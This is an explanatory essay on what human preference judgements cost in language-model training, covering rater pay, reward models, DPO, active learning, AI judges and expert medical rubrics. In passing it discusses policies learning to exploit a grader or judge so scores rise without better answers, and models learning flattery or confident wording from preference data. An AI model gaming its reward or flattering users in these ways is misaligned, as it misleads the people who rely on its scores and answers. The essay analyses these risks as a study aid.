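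In offline DPO, the policy can't test its outputs on a judge during training, so it can't discover a trick that is absent from the comparisons. It can still learn any trick that people rewarded in them, such as confident wording or unnecessary length. Without new judgements, neither people nor a reward model can correct the policy when its writing starts to get worse.

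## What human judgements cost

Unless a product's users supply judgements for nothing, the developer has to buy them. The bill is

cost = outputs × verdicts per output × hours per verdict × hourly pay × (1 + checking) × mark-up ÷ share kept

Checking is reviewers' time as a fraction of raters' time. The mark-up is what the developer pays a data vendor for each dollar that reaches the workers. The share kept is the fraction of verdicts that are usable.

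### One run or a reusable set

In the simplest case, each output is judged once, with no checking, mark-up or waste. Suppose a general rater takes one minute and earns $30 an hour, while a specialist takes 30 minutes and earns $150 an hour. The times are assumptions, but the rates are realistic. AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, offered people with specialised knowledge a range starting at $30 an hour. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) gives $150 "and beyond" for highly qualified professionals.

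| Rater | 512,000 verdicts, used as rewards in one run | 50,000 comparisons, stored for reuse |
|---|---|---|
| General, 1 minute at $30 an hour | 8,533 hours, $256,000 | 833 hours, $25,000 |
| Specialist, 30 minutes at $150 an hour | 256,000 hours, $38.4 million | 25,000 hours, $3.75 million |

With direct human reward, the developer pays for new judgements in every run, so ten runs with general raters cost $2.56 million. The 50,000 comparisons cost $25,000 in total for all ten runs, whether the developer uses them for DPO or to train a reward model.

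That is the most favourable case for stored comparisons, since they become less relevant as the policy changes. A developer who buys a new set of 50,000 ten times spends $250,000, nearly as much as a single run with direct human reward. How much the developer saves therefore depends on how many runs can use each set. Usually several can, because developers try different settings and model sizes before they settle on a policy.

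### The computing bill for a reward model

Using a reward model adds the cost of running it, but that cost is very small if the model only produces a score. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. A reward model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 trillion operations to score a prompt and response totalling 1,000 tokens. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second computes one score in 0.04 seconds and 512,000 scores in 5.7 hours. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, those scores cost about $17.

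These are round figures for illustration, and real systems waste some of their capacity. But even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be under 1% of the general raters' $256,000. Training the reward model adds little, so nearly all the money goes on the labels. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as scoring, so one pass through 50,000 comparisons costs about $10 on the same assumptions.

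A judge model that writes out its reasoning can need as much computing as training the policy, which could be expensive on long tasks. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for an article published by the research group Epoch AI, cite an estimate that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of computing per task. A judge that needs as much computing as the policy would add another $2,400, enough to buy 32 specialist verdicts at $75 each. The judge is therefore cheaper than paying a specialist to judge every attempt only if the policy makes more than 32 attempts at the task. That seems likely, since several interviewees spoke of looking for at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

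### Disagreement, waste and the vendor's share

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so one judgement may not be enough. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time in 2022. The raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time that year. If two raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 63% agreement means that each picks the better response about 75% of the time, and 73% agreement means about 84%. Taking the majority of three judgements would raise those figures to 85% and 93%, but would cost three times as much.

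Little comparable information exists about the data behind current models. Nathan Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls collecting human data one of the most opaque parts of the process. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it.

Checking can cost as much as the original work. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that finding experts was easier than managing them and controlling quality. One worry was that contractors would get a language model to do the job, leaving the developer paying expert rates for the model's answers. Another was that a task might be impossible. A vendor can rule this out by having a second person solve the task without seeing the answer, but that roughly doubles the labour.

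Developers throw out some of the data they buy. Lambert describes a small contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches, while the two sides are still working out the instructions, and hopes the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week. If the training system isn't ready when the data arrive, they become outdated. Lambert thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on data that never contributed to a final model.

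The vendor also takes a share. Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data, pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, according to the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. A developer therefore pays about $1.50 for each dollar the workers receive.

Suppose each comparison gets three verdicts, checking adds 20%, the mark-up is a factor of 1.5 and 80% of the data is usable. The cost rises by a factor of 3 × 1.2 × 1.5 / 0.8 = 6.75, which takes a comparison from 50 cents to about $3.38. The set of 50,000 then costs $169,000 with general raters and $25 million with specialists, and a $500,000 contract buys about 148,000 comparisons from general raters. The total is a guess because only the mark-up has a source, but leaving these items out would clearly be worse.

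Direct human reward does not need the repeat verdicts, because each update already averages over many outputs. With the other additions, a run with general raters would cost $576,000.

### How many labels developers have used

In 2020 OpenAI used about 65,000 human comparisons to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI's raters ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking gave six to 36 comparisons instead of the one that a single choice would have given. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, over 14 rounds.

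If each comparison took one minute and raters earned $30 an hour, OpenAI's 65,000 comparisons would cost about $32,000 and Meta's 1.4 million about $700,000. Meta probably paid much more, since its raters also wrote the prompts.

Developers of the leading models no longer publish such figures. Lambert says Nvidia's HelpSteer series is the largest recent release of human preference data, and the 2025 HelpSteer3-Preference has only a little over 40,000 comparisons. Developers with smaller budgets often use judgements from AI models instead. Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown, so a laboratory's spending on people doesn't reveal how many preference labels it bought.

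### What raters earn

Pay depends heavily on where people live and what they know. AFP reports that Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five platforms from home in Colombia, earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. In the United States, 160 data workers surveyed for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, had a median wage of $15 an hour, half the general rate in the worked case. The survey covered people who do several kinds of data work.

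Specialists can earn far more. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a 30-minute judgement costs $200, and 50,000 of them cost $10 million. The title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure.

Few people can be earning that much for a full week. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the number of professionals working through Mercor at about 30,000 a week. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, so its contractors received roughly $409 million, or about $525 each per week. That is three and a half hours' pay at $150 an hour. Either most of them work very little or most earn much less than the advertised rates.

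Better models can also make each expert-written task cost more, even if the hourly rate stays the same. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes an expert who wrote linguistics tasks that OpenAI's models couldn't do. The expert managed three or four a week with o3, but only one or two with GPT-5 in 2025. If the expert's hours and hourly rate didn't change, each task cost at least 1.5 times as much.

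### Paying for criteria instead of verdicts

Much of the expensive work no longer consists of choosing between two responses. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, calls preference data a crude signal that may teach a model to tell users they have made an excellent point instead of teaching it to check facts. Experts' judgements often only made the models sound more expert.

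AI companies have therefore started paying professionals to write down what good work looks like. 凤凰网's article describes a former journalist, identified as Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours. An automatic judge can apply such a list to as many responses as the policy generates.

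Barber and Denain found that a training task with its grader usually costs between $200 and $2,000. If the policy attempts a $2,000 task 128 times, each attempt costs about $16, compared with $75 for a specialist's verdict. As with a reward model, the developer pays for the task and grader once and reuses them, but the policy may learn to exploit the grader. The people Barber and Denain interviewed considered resistance to such exploitation the most important mark of a task's quality.

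### What laboratories spend

About 91% of Mercor's $614 million came from companies that build large AI models. By June 2026 its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, 茄子 reports, citing The Information. Nvidia still relies heavily on AI-generated data, but it paid Mercor tens of millions of dollars in one quarter for data labelled by experts in fields such as law and finance, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *数据标注商Mercor估值飙升至200亿美元 英伟达(NVDA.US)或参投以加码开源AI* (2026). Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

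These sums cover much more than preference labels, including written answers, scoring criteria and simulated workplaces where agents practise. No public figure separates the cost of judgements from the rest. Oxford Economics (2025) estimated the whole American data annotation market in 2024 at between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion, in a report that Scale AI hosts on its website.

How the cost of human judgements compares with the cost of computing depends on which computing is counted. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang found that the main labelling companies' combined revenue in 2024 was 3.1 times the cost of the training runs for six leading models. But labelling companies sell to many customers, including the US Defense Department in Scale AI's case, while the computing figure covers only the final run for each model and leaves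 out all the earlier experiments.

Barber and Denain compare broader budgets instead and reach the opposite conclusion, that computing is by far the larger expense. They report a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over a year on training environments.

For a small project, labels can easily cost more than computing. Zhu and Kang give the example of SkyRL-SQL, a model trained to write database queries, which used $360 of computing and 600 examples. They assume that an expert would charge $100 per example, so the labels would cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. Their larger example, MiniMax-M1, used $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples. Human labelling would have cost $14 million at the same price, but MiniMax may have paid much less by taking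 answers from another model.

### Working conditions and label quality

The hourly rate overstates what workers earn for their time if they also wait unpaid for tasks. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they received any pay when no tasks were available. Someone with the median 29 paid hours at $15 an hour who also waits eight hours unpaid earns an average of $11.76 an hour over the 37 hours.

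Workers' training can also be unpaid. A lawsuit against Surge AI, one of Mercor's main competitors, accuses it of requiring unpaid training, failing to pay for overtime and ending projects without warning. Surge has said the suit has no merit. Workers have also sued Scale AI over unpaid wages. Scale declined to discuss the cases with AFP but said it publishes its pay bands and matches or exceeds the local minimum wage.

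Well-paid work can be just as unstable. Katya's project stopped two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Mercor then offered her a job rating chatbot conversations, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening. Having just lost one project, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

These conditions probably affect the labels. In the survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training. These are workers' opinions, and the survey did not measure the accuracy of their labels. But payment by the task gives people a reason to hurry. At 25 cents a task, a rater who spends one minute on each earns $15 an hour, while one who spends three minutes checking the facts earns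 $5.

Hurried raters are also likely to share mistakes, such as trusting a response because it sounds confident, and extra verdicts don't correct those. At $30 an hour, $75,000 buys either three one-minute verdicts or one three-minute verdict on each of 50,000 comparisons. The three short verdicts are probably better if the raters are careless in different ways, but the longer one is better if they all miss the same false claims. Even three minutes wasn't enough for the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment, though.

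## Getting more from each judgement

Many judgements teach a reward model almost nothing because it could already predict them. The developer still pays the rater the same for each one. Developers can save money by asking only about comparisons that are likely to be informative, which researchers call active learning, or by having an AI model judge the easy cases.

### Learning after every 64 verdicts

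Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an unusually large saving from active learning in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, maths and other subjects. They simulated human judges with a much larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human judgements. It scored two responses, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into the probability of choosing the first, and then chose at random with that probability.

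They compared four methods, all of which use a reward model:

| Method | Responses that the judge compares | When the reward model and policy learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting model | After all the verdicts are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | From scratch after every 25,600 verdicts |
| Online | Two from the current policy | After every 64 verdicts |
| Information-directed | The most informative two of 16 from the current policy | After every 64 verdicts |

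"Offline" here describes only the verdicts. The policy still trains on fresh responses, but the reward model that scores them has learned only from the starting model's responses.

In each step of the online method, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the judge compares two randomly chosen responses to each prompt. The verdicts are used to update the reward model, which then supplies the rewards for the policy. For each prompt, the policy learns from the judged pair and from the pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It then learns from two more pairs for each of 64 new prompts, without any verdicts from the judge. The policy therefore trains on up to 256 pairs for every 64 verdicts.

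A response's reward is its predicted chance of beating the other response, minus a half. If the reward model gives one response a 73% chance, that response's reward is +0.23 and the other's is −0.23.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Training more slowly, or going back to a version from before the collapse, gave worse results. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, the "affirmative nudge", to every reward. With a nudge of 0.05, for example, the rewards above become +0.28 and −0.18.

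They don't explain why adding a constant to every reward works. It normally makes no difference on average, just as subtracting a baseline doesn't. But when this policy writes responses for training, it picks each token from its five most probable ones, so the constant moves probability towards those five and away from the rest. This could prevent a problem that can occur in DPO, where probability drifts to text that nobody has judged.

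### Choosing which pair to judge

The information-directed method adds 100 heads to the reward model. Each head is a small network that turns the reward model's internal state into a score, and part of each head keeps its initial random values throughout training. The heads learn from the same judgements, so they should give similar scores to responses like those already judged. Their different random parts keep their scores different on other responses. Together, the heads add less than 5% to the model's parameters.

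Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the method sends the judge the pair whose predictions vary most. With only three heads, predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 would have a variance of 0.107, while three predictions of 0.5 would have a variance of zero. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second all the heads predict a toss-up, so they would learn little from a verdict.

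One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 verdicts to match the offline method with 200,000. At 50 cents a verdict, that would reduce the cost of verdicts from $100,000 to less than $10,000. Generating 16 responses instead of two takes more computing, but for a model of this size the extra cost is probably below one cent per prompt.

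Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two- to fivefold. One of those studies, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), also used uncertainty to choose comparisons, but updated only the reward model and left the policy fixed.

The 2026 experiment also included online training without a reward model. The best version beat the offline method but fell well short of the online method with a reward model. This is evidence that a reward model helps even when the judge sees fresh outputs. Its strength is hard to assess, though, because Asghari and colleagues don't describe the direct methods they tried or how carefully they tuned them. They also chose not to publish enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

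### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues predict that the information-directed method with 1 million verdicts would match the offline method with 1 billion. They get this figure by fitting a curve to each method's results:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of verdicts, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger b means the win rate approaches 100% faster as verdicts accumulate.

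The experiments used at most 200,000 verdicts, so the offline curve extends 5,000 times beyond the data. Small errors in the fit matter a great deal at that distance. The information-directed method goes from 20,000 verdicts to 1 million, a 50-fold increase, while the offline method goes from 200,000 to 1 billion, a 5,000-fold increase. For the two to stay level, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the gain at 1 million verdicts would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

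The curve also assumes that the offline method would eventually win every comparison if it had enough verdicts. If its reward model stopped improving before then, no number of verdicts would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless. The thousandfold gain is a guess about two curves, unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured. A huge ratio can also reflect a modest difference in quality when extra verdicts bring little improvement.

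### What a simulated judge leaves out

The simulated judge gives each response a single score and chooses between responses using the Bradley-Terry formula, as the reward model assumes. Its preferences can't be circular, and they don't represent groups of people with different tastes. DPO makes the same assumption, so this alone doesn't explain why the direct methods did worse. But the judge is also a reward model, so it may be unusually easy for another reward model to imitate. In that situation, Shi and colleagues' theory favours the reward-model route if the policy is too limited to express the best behaviour.

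Asghari and colleagues partly guarded against this by using a judge much larger than Gemma, to make its choices hard to predict. The judge also chooses almost at random between responses with similar scores, which imitates one kind of human inconsistency.

A more serious problem is that the same simulated judge supplied the training verdicts and measured the final win rate. If the policy learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, its win rate could rise without its responses getting better. A method that learns the judge's preferences ten times faster could also learn the judge's mistakes faster. Having real people judge the final policies' responses would help show whether they had improved, even if the simulated judge still supplied all the training verdicts.

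### Active selection without a reward model

DPO's implicit reward can also be used to choose which comparisons to have judged. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that does this in rounds. In each round, the policy writes three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. The method selects 50 of them for judgement, and DPO trains the policy on the verdicts.

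To select a pair, the method calculates how the policy's parameters would have to change to widen the gap between the two implicit rewards. It favours pairs whose required changes differ from those of the pairs already selected. In a simplified case, a pair's value is 1/√(1 + m), where m is the number of earlier pairs that require the same change, so the value falls from 1 when there are no such pairs to 0.32 when there are nine.

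Lin and colleagues tested this on three models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. With the same number of verdicts, ActiveDPO generally produced higher-scoring responses than random selection or two earlier active methods. One of the earlier methods, which favours pairs with a large gap in implicit reward, did worse than random selection on Llama 2 7B. Early in training, the policy ranks many of these pairs incorrectly, and a verdict can correct it. Later, the method mostly collects verdicts on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

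They expect the choice of method to matter less when verdicts are very noisy or the model is large. Both conditions are common in commercial training. A reward model both supplied the verdicts and scored the results, so this experiment has the same weakness as DeepMind's.

Another of their tests suggests that well-chosen comparisons are harder to reuse. They fine-tuned Gemma 2B on two sets of examples and ran DPO on each version with three preference datasets. One dataset gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. A developer who selects comparisons for the current policy may therefore find them less useful for the next one, which would reduce the saving.

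Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change which responses the policy writes instead of choosing among pairs it has already written. They add a bonus to online DPO that is larger for responses in comparisons unlike earlier ones. After three rounds, Llama 3 8B reached 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 36.1% for ordinary online DPO and 40.1% for the best other method with a bonus. On prompts like those used in training, the win rate rose only from 72.5% to 74.1%.

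The method also worked on programming problems, where tests rather than an AI judge decided which of two programs was better. A model trained with the bonus solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% for online DPO. But doubling the weight of the bonus, which encouraged more exploration, cut the win rate on general prompts from 92.8% to 89.6%, below the 91.2% for online DPO. All the methods ran for the same number of rounds, so the results show that the bonus can produce a better policy for the same effort, but they don't measure how many verdicts a developer could save.

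### When uncertain comparisons don't help

Choosing uncertain comparisons has a mixed record. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the verdicts. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. In tests with simulated verdicts, this did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random.

They called their measure of uncertainty a crude approximation. Three models give a rough estimate of disagreement, and DeepMind's 100 heads should give a steadier one. Even with a better estimate, the pairs on which models disagree may include strange or confusing behaviour that the policy rarely produces, so a reward model trained mostly on them could become less accurate on ordinary behaviour. People may also find such pairs hard to judge. These experiments can't show how often that happens, because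 they used simulated judges, which never misunderstand a clip.

Christiano and colleagues saw little financial reason to reduce the number of judgements further. They estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human judgements at the US minimum wage. The financial reason is much stronger when a specialist charges $75 for one judgement.

### Returns to more labels

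If extra labels stop helping, a developer can save money by buying fewer. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that gains levelled off mainly as they increased the number of prompts used to train the policy, and those prompts need no human judgements. The paper is nonetheless often cited as evidence that extra labels stop helping. Asghari and colleagues, for example, cite it as finding that far more preference data brings only insignificant gains.

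During training on more than 200,000 prompts, the policy's results on maths and programming tests improved quickly and then levelled off, while its score from the reward model kept rising. Generating more responses to each prompt helped most when the number went from one to four. Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests was 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy and 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter one.

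Hou and colleagues varied the number of maths questions in the reward model's training data from about 1,400 to 11,000, with 40 solutions to each. The model's ability to pick a good solution improved almost in proportion to the number of questions. When the total number of solutions was fixed, it worked better to have more questions with fewer solutions each. A developer who can collect 10,000 judgements should probably spread them over many prompts.

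These labels recorded whether a maths solution was correct, so the result may not hold for people's preferences. On a test of Chinese-language chat, policies trained with the larger reward model did worse than those trained with a smaller one. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger model had learned the noise in the human data.

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also attributes the problem to prompts. When its researchers raised the amount of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%, the policy got worse. They concluded that good training prompts are scarce. More human verdicts may still be useful to a developer, since neither study shows otherwise. Gao and colleagues' experiments and Aouad and colleagues' formula suggest that extra comparisons keep helping, but by less and less.

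### Letting AI label the easy cases

An AI judge can be far cheaper than a person. If a comparison is 1,500 tokens long and a judge model costs $3 per million input tokens, one verdict costs about half a cent, ignoring the few tokens the judge writes. At that rate, 50,000 verdicts cost $225, compared with $25,000 for general raters. These prices are assumptions, and a judge that reasons at length would cost several times more, but it would still be much cheaper than the raters.

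Replacing human labels with AI labels doesn't help if the AI labels are wrong where it matters. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) therefore sends people only the comparisons that an AI judge is likely to get wrong. GPT-4o labels the whole dataset, and a reward model is trained on its labels. The method keeps the labels that the reward model's scores strongly support and reverses those they strongly contradict. People judge the doubtful cases closest to the reversed ones. A new reward model is then trained on the kept labels and the human ones, with each human label copied several times to give it more weight, and the process repeats.

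On Anthropic's conversations, GPT-4o's labels matched human preferences 74.7% of the time. When humans labelled 6% of the data, the resulting reward model was 89.6% accurate. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7% human labels. Five rounds of the same process without human labels left accuracy at about 75% on both datasets, so the human labels supplied information that the AI labels lacked.

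The researchers then trained policies with DPO. The figures are win rates against the model before preference training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

| Labels | Anthropic's conversations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging random cases | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people judging doubtful cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

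AI labels were almost as good as human ones for summaries, but for the conversations, the policy trained on them was no better than the original. A developer can't assume that an AI judge that works on one task will work on another.

The mixed labels even beat a full set of human labels. The researchers attribute this to their method leaving out noisy labels, which is plausible, but the final judge was also an AI model and may have shared some of GPT-4o's preferences. The accuracy figures also need caution, because Anthropic's own reward model matched its crowdworkers' choices only 74% of the time. An accuracy of 89.6% suggests that the test labels were more consistent than ordinary crowdworkers' choices.

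If the method worked as well elsewhere, a developer with 50,000 comparisons would need people to judge only about 3,000. That would cost $1,500 instead of $25,000 with general raters, or $225,000 instead of $3.75 million with specialists. The real saving would be smaller because people probably take longer over doubtful cases and disagree about them more.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar division of labour to 40 million comparisons from public datasets. People carefully checked a small set, looking up facts with search engines and running code. Whenever the reward model got one of these comparisons wrong, the system found up to eight similar ones for AI models to label. If the reward model was right with 90% confidence, the system found only one. The AI models received similar human-labelled comparisons as examples to guide their labels. This stage produced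 about a million comparisons. AI models then filtered and relabelled the rest without human help, and the final training set had 26 million.

One of their tests measures how often a judge picks the response that real people preferred:

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 70.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.7% |
| Skywork reward model, 1.7 billion parameters | 67.6% |
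| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% |
| Skywork reward model, 0.6 billion parameters | 65.3% |

The larger Skywork model, one of several versions, is built on Qwen3. Even the version with 1.7 billion parameters did as well as GPT-4o with a fraction of the computation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and newer judges may do better. But no judge can agree with everyone when people disagree, and pairs of human raters in the 2022 studies agreed only 63% to 73% of the time. An AI judge that agrees with people 70% of the time may therefore be about as reliable as another human rater.

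A single AI judge makes the same kinds of mistake throughout the dataset, so it isn't equivalent to one more rater. Combining several AI models, as the Skywork researchers did, helps only with mistakes that the models don't share.

A strong LLM judge can still correct a weaker reward model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, note that strong judges which reason before answering handle unfamiliar responses better but cost much more to run. Their method uses the reward model for most responses and sends the judge only those about which the reward model is uncertain. A developer could send responses to people when the judge is also uncertain. People would also need to check a random sample, to catch responses about which both models are confident but wrong.

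## Scarce experts, slow judgements and urgent tasks

Suppose only 30 people can judge a certain kind of answer, each can spare four hours a week, and a verdict takes ten minutes. They would produce 720 verdicts a week. A training run that uses 512,000 verdicts as direct rewards would take them nearly 14 years, however much the developer pays. A set of 5,000 comparisons would take about seven weeks, so the practical options are DPO, a reward model, or some way of getting more than verdicts from the experts.

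### Small sets of expert verdicts

A reward model trained on very few verdicts easily learns to reward irrelevant features. Suppose an expert judges 50 pairs of responses, and the responses differ in 1,000 irrelevant ways, each as likely to favour the chosen response as the rejected one. By luck alone, about three of those differences will match the expert's choice in at least 35 of the 50 pairs, or 70%. Human raters in the 2022 studies agreed with each other about that often, so a coincidence can fit the verdicts as well as a real reason does. With 500 pairs, a coincidental match of 70% almost never happens. More verdicts on the same narrow topic don't fully solve the problem, though. *GFRIEND* (2025) attributes poor generalisation partly to a lack of variety in the comparisons.

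DPO can learn the same coincidences as a reward model, because it fits the same judgements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that DPO overfits its training pairs, whereas reinforcement learning goes on to find unfamiliar responses that the reward model overrates. DPO may therefore do less damage with a small dataset, but it doesn't necessarily learn more from each judgement. In theory and in small experiments, Shi and colleagues found that reward models learned more than DPO from scarce comparisons.

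*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO on medical tasks with fewer than 5,000 training examples each. The models first learned to imitate correct answers, then trained with DPO. For one task, a single physician sorted patients' messages by urgency and by whether a doctor or a medical assistant should reply. The training set had 1,300 messages. The rejected answer was the option the physician hadn't chosen, so each comparison took only one judgement. The triage figures below are F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

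| Task | Model | Before training | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should reply | Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Who should reply | Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Urgency | Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Urgency | Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Medical exam questions | Llama 3 8B | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| Medical exam questions | Mistral 7B | 22% | 33% | 40% |

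DPO usually helped when the task required judgement. It added nothing on a simpler task with a clear rule, recognising descriptions of urinary tract infections, where imitation alone brought both models to a score of at least 0.97. These results show that DPO can work with small expert datasets. Savage and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so the results don't show that DPO works better than one.

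DPO also depends on what the model already knows. *MedLLM* (2026) applied it to a medical model with only about 100 million parameters. The gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers grew sharply, but accuracy hardly changed.

Developers sometimes avoid expert comparisons by treating a reference answer as the preferred response and a model's own answer as the rejected one. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) points out that the two also differ in length and structure, so a model trained with DPO can learn the style of the reference answers while its clinical accuracy stalls. Savage and colleagues' test of summarising hospital notes has this weakness, because GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and Llama 2 wrote the rejected ones. GPT-4 also judged the results, so some of the rise in Llama 3's rating, from 4.11 to 4.34 out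 of 5, may reflect a preference for GPT-4's own style.

### The habits of a few raters

The same physician sorted the training and test messages, so the test measures how well the models copied that physician, including any habits that colleagues would dispute.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether medical responses met particular criteria. Differences in the physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation. On these figures, a fairly lenient physician would pass about 82% of responses, compared with an average of 76%. Having raters compare responses, or adjusting for each rater's baseline, largely removes even this effect.

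Physicians' opinions of particular responses are a bigger problem, because those who judged the same response on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered this by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few eccentric raters didn't cause the disagreement. Missing information or ambiguous wording in a conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer prompts might therefore help, but only a little, because these factors explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

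Experts sometimes disagree on principle. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that board-certified psychiatrists couldn't reach a reliable consensus on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, because they held different clinical philosophies. A panel drawn from one school of thought might agree more, but the policy would then learn that school's views, and collecting more judgements from the same panel wouldn't reveal the problem.

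Ordinary users can't fully replace the experts either. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, had three physicians rejudge each of 7,034 medical comparisons that users had already judged. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of them, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. The physicians agreed with the users only 60% to 64% of the time.

### Writing the criteria once

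A rubric is a list of criteria like the ones Mercor's contractors write. A language model uses the expert's rubric to grade every response to the same prompt.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a simple formula:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

They give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoiding common mistakes 0.9. Suppose a parent asks whether a feverish baby needs a doctor. The rubric might include asking the baby's age (1.0), listing warning signs (1.0), explaining how to take a temperature (0.3) and not recommending aspirin (0.9). A response that does everything except ask the baby's age scores 2.2 / 3.2 = 0.69.

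The grader replaces the reward model, and the policy trains on the grader's scores in the same way. The grader is usually a general language model, so developers don't need thousands of expert verdicts to train it. But they rely on it to apply the criteria as the expert meant them.

The best-known collection of medical rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test models. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it.

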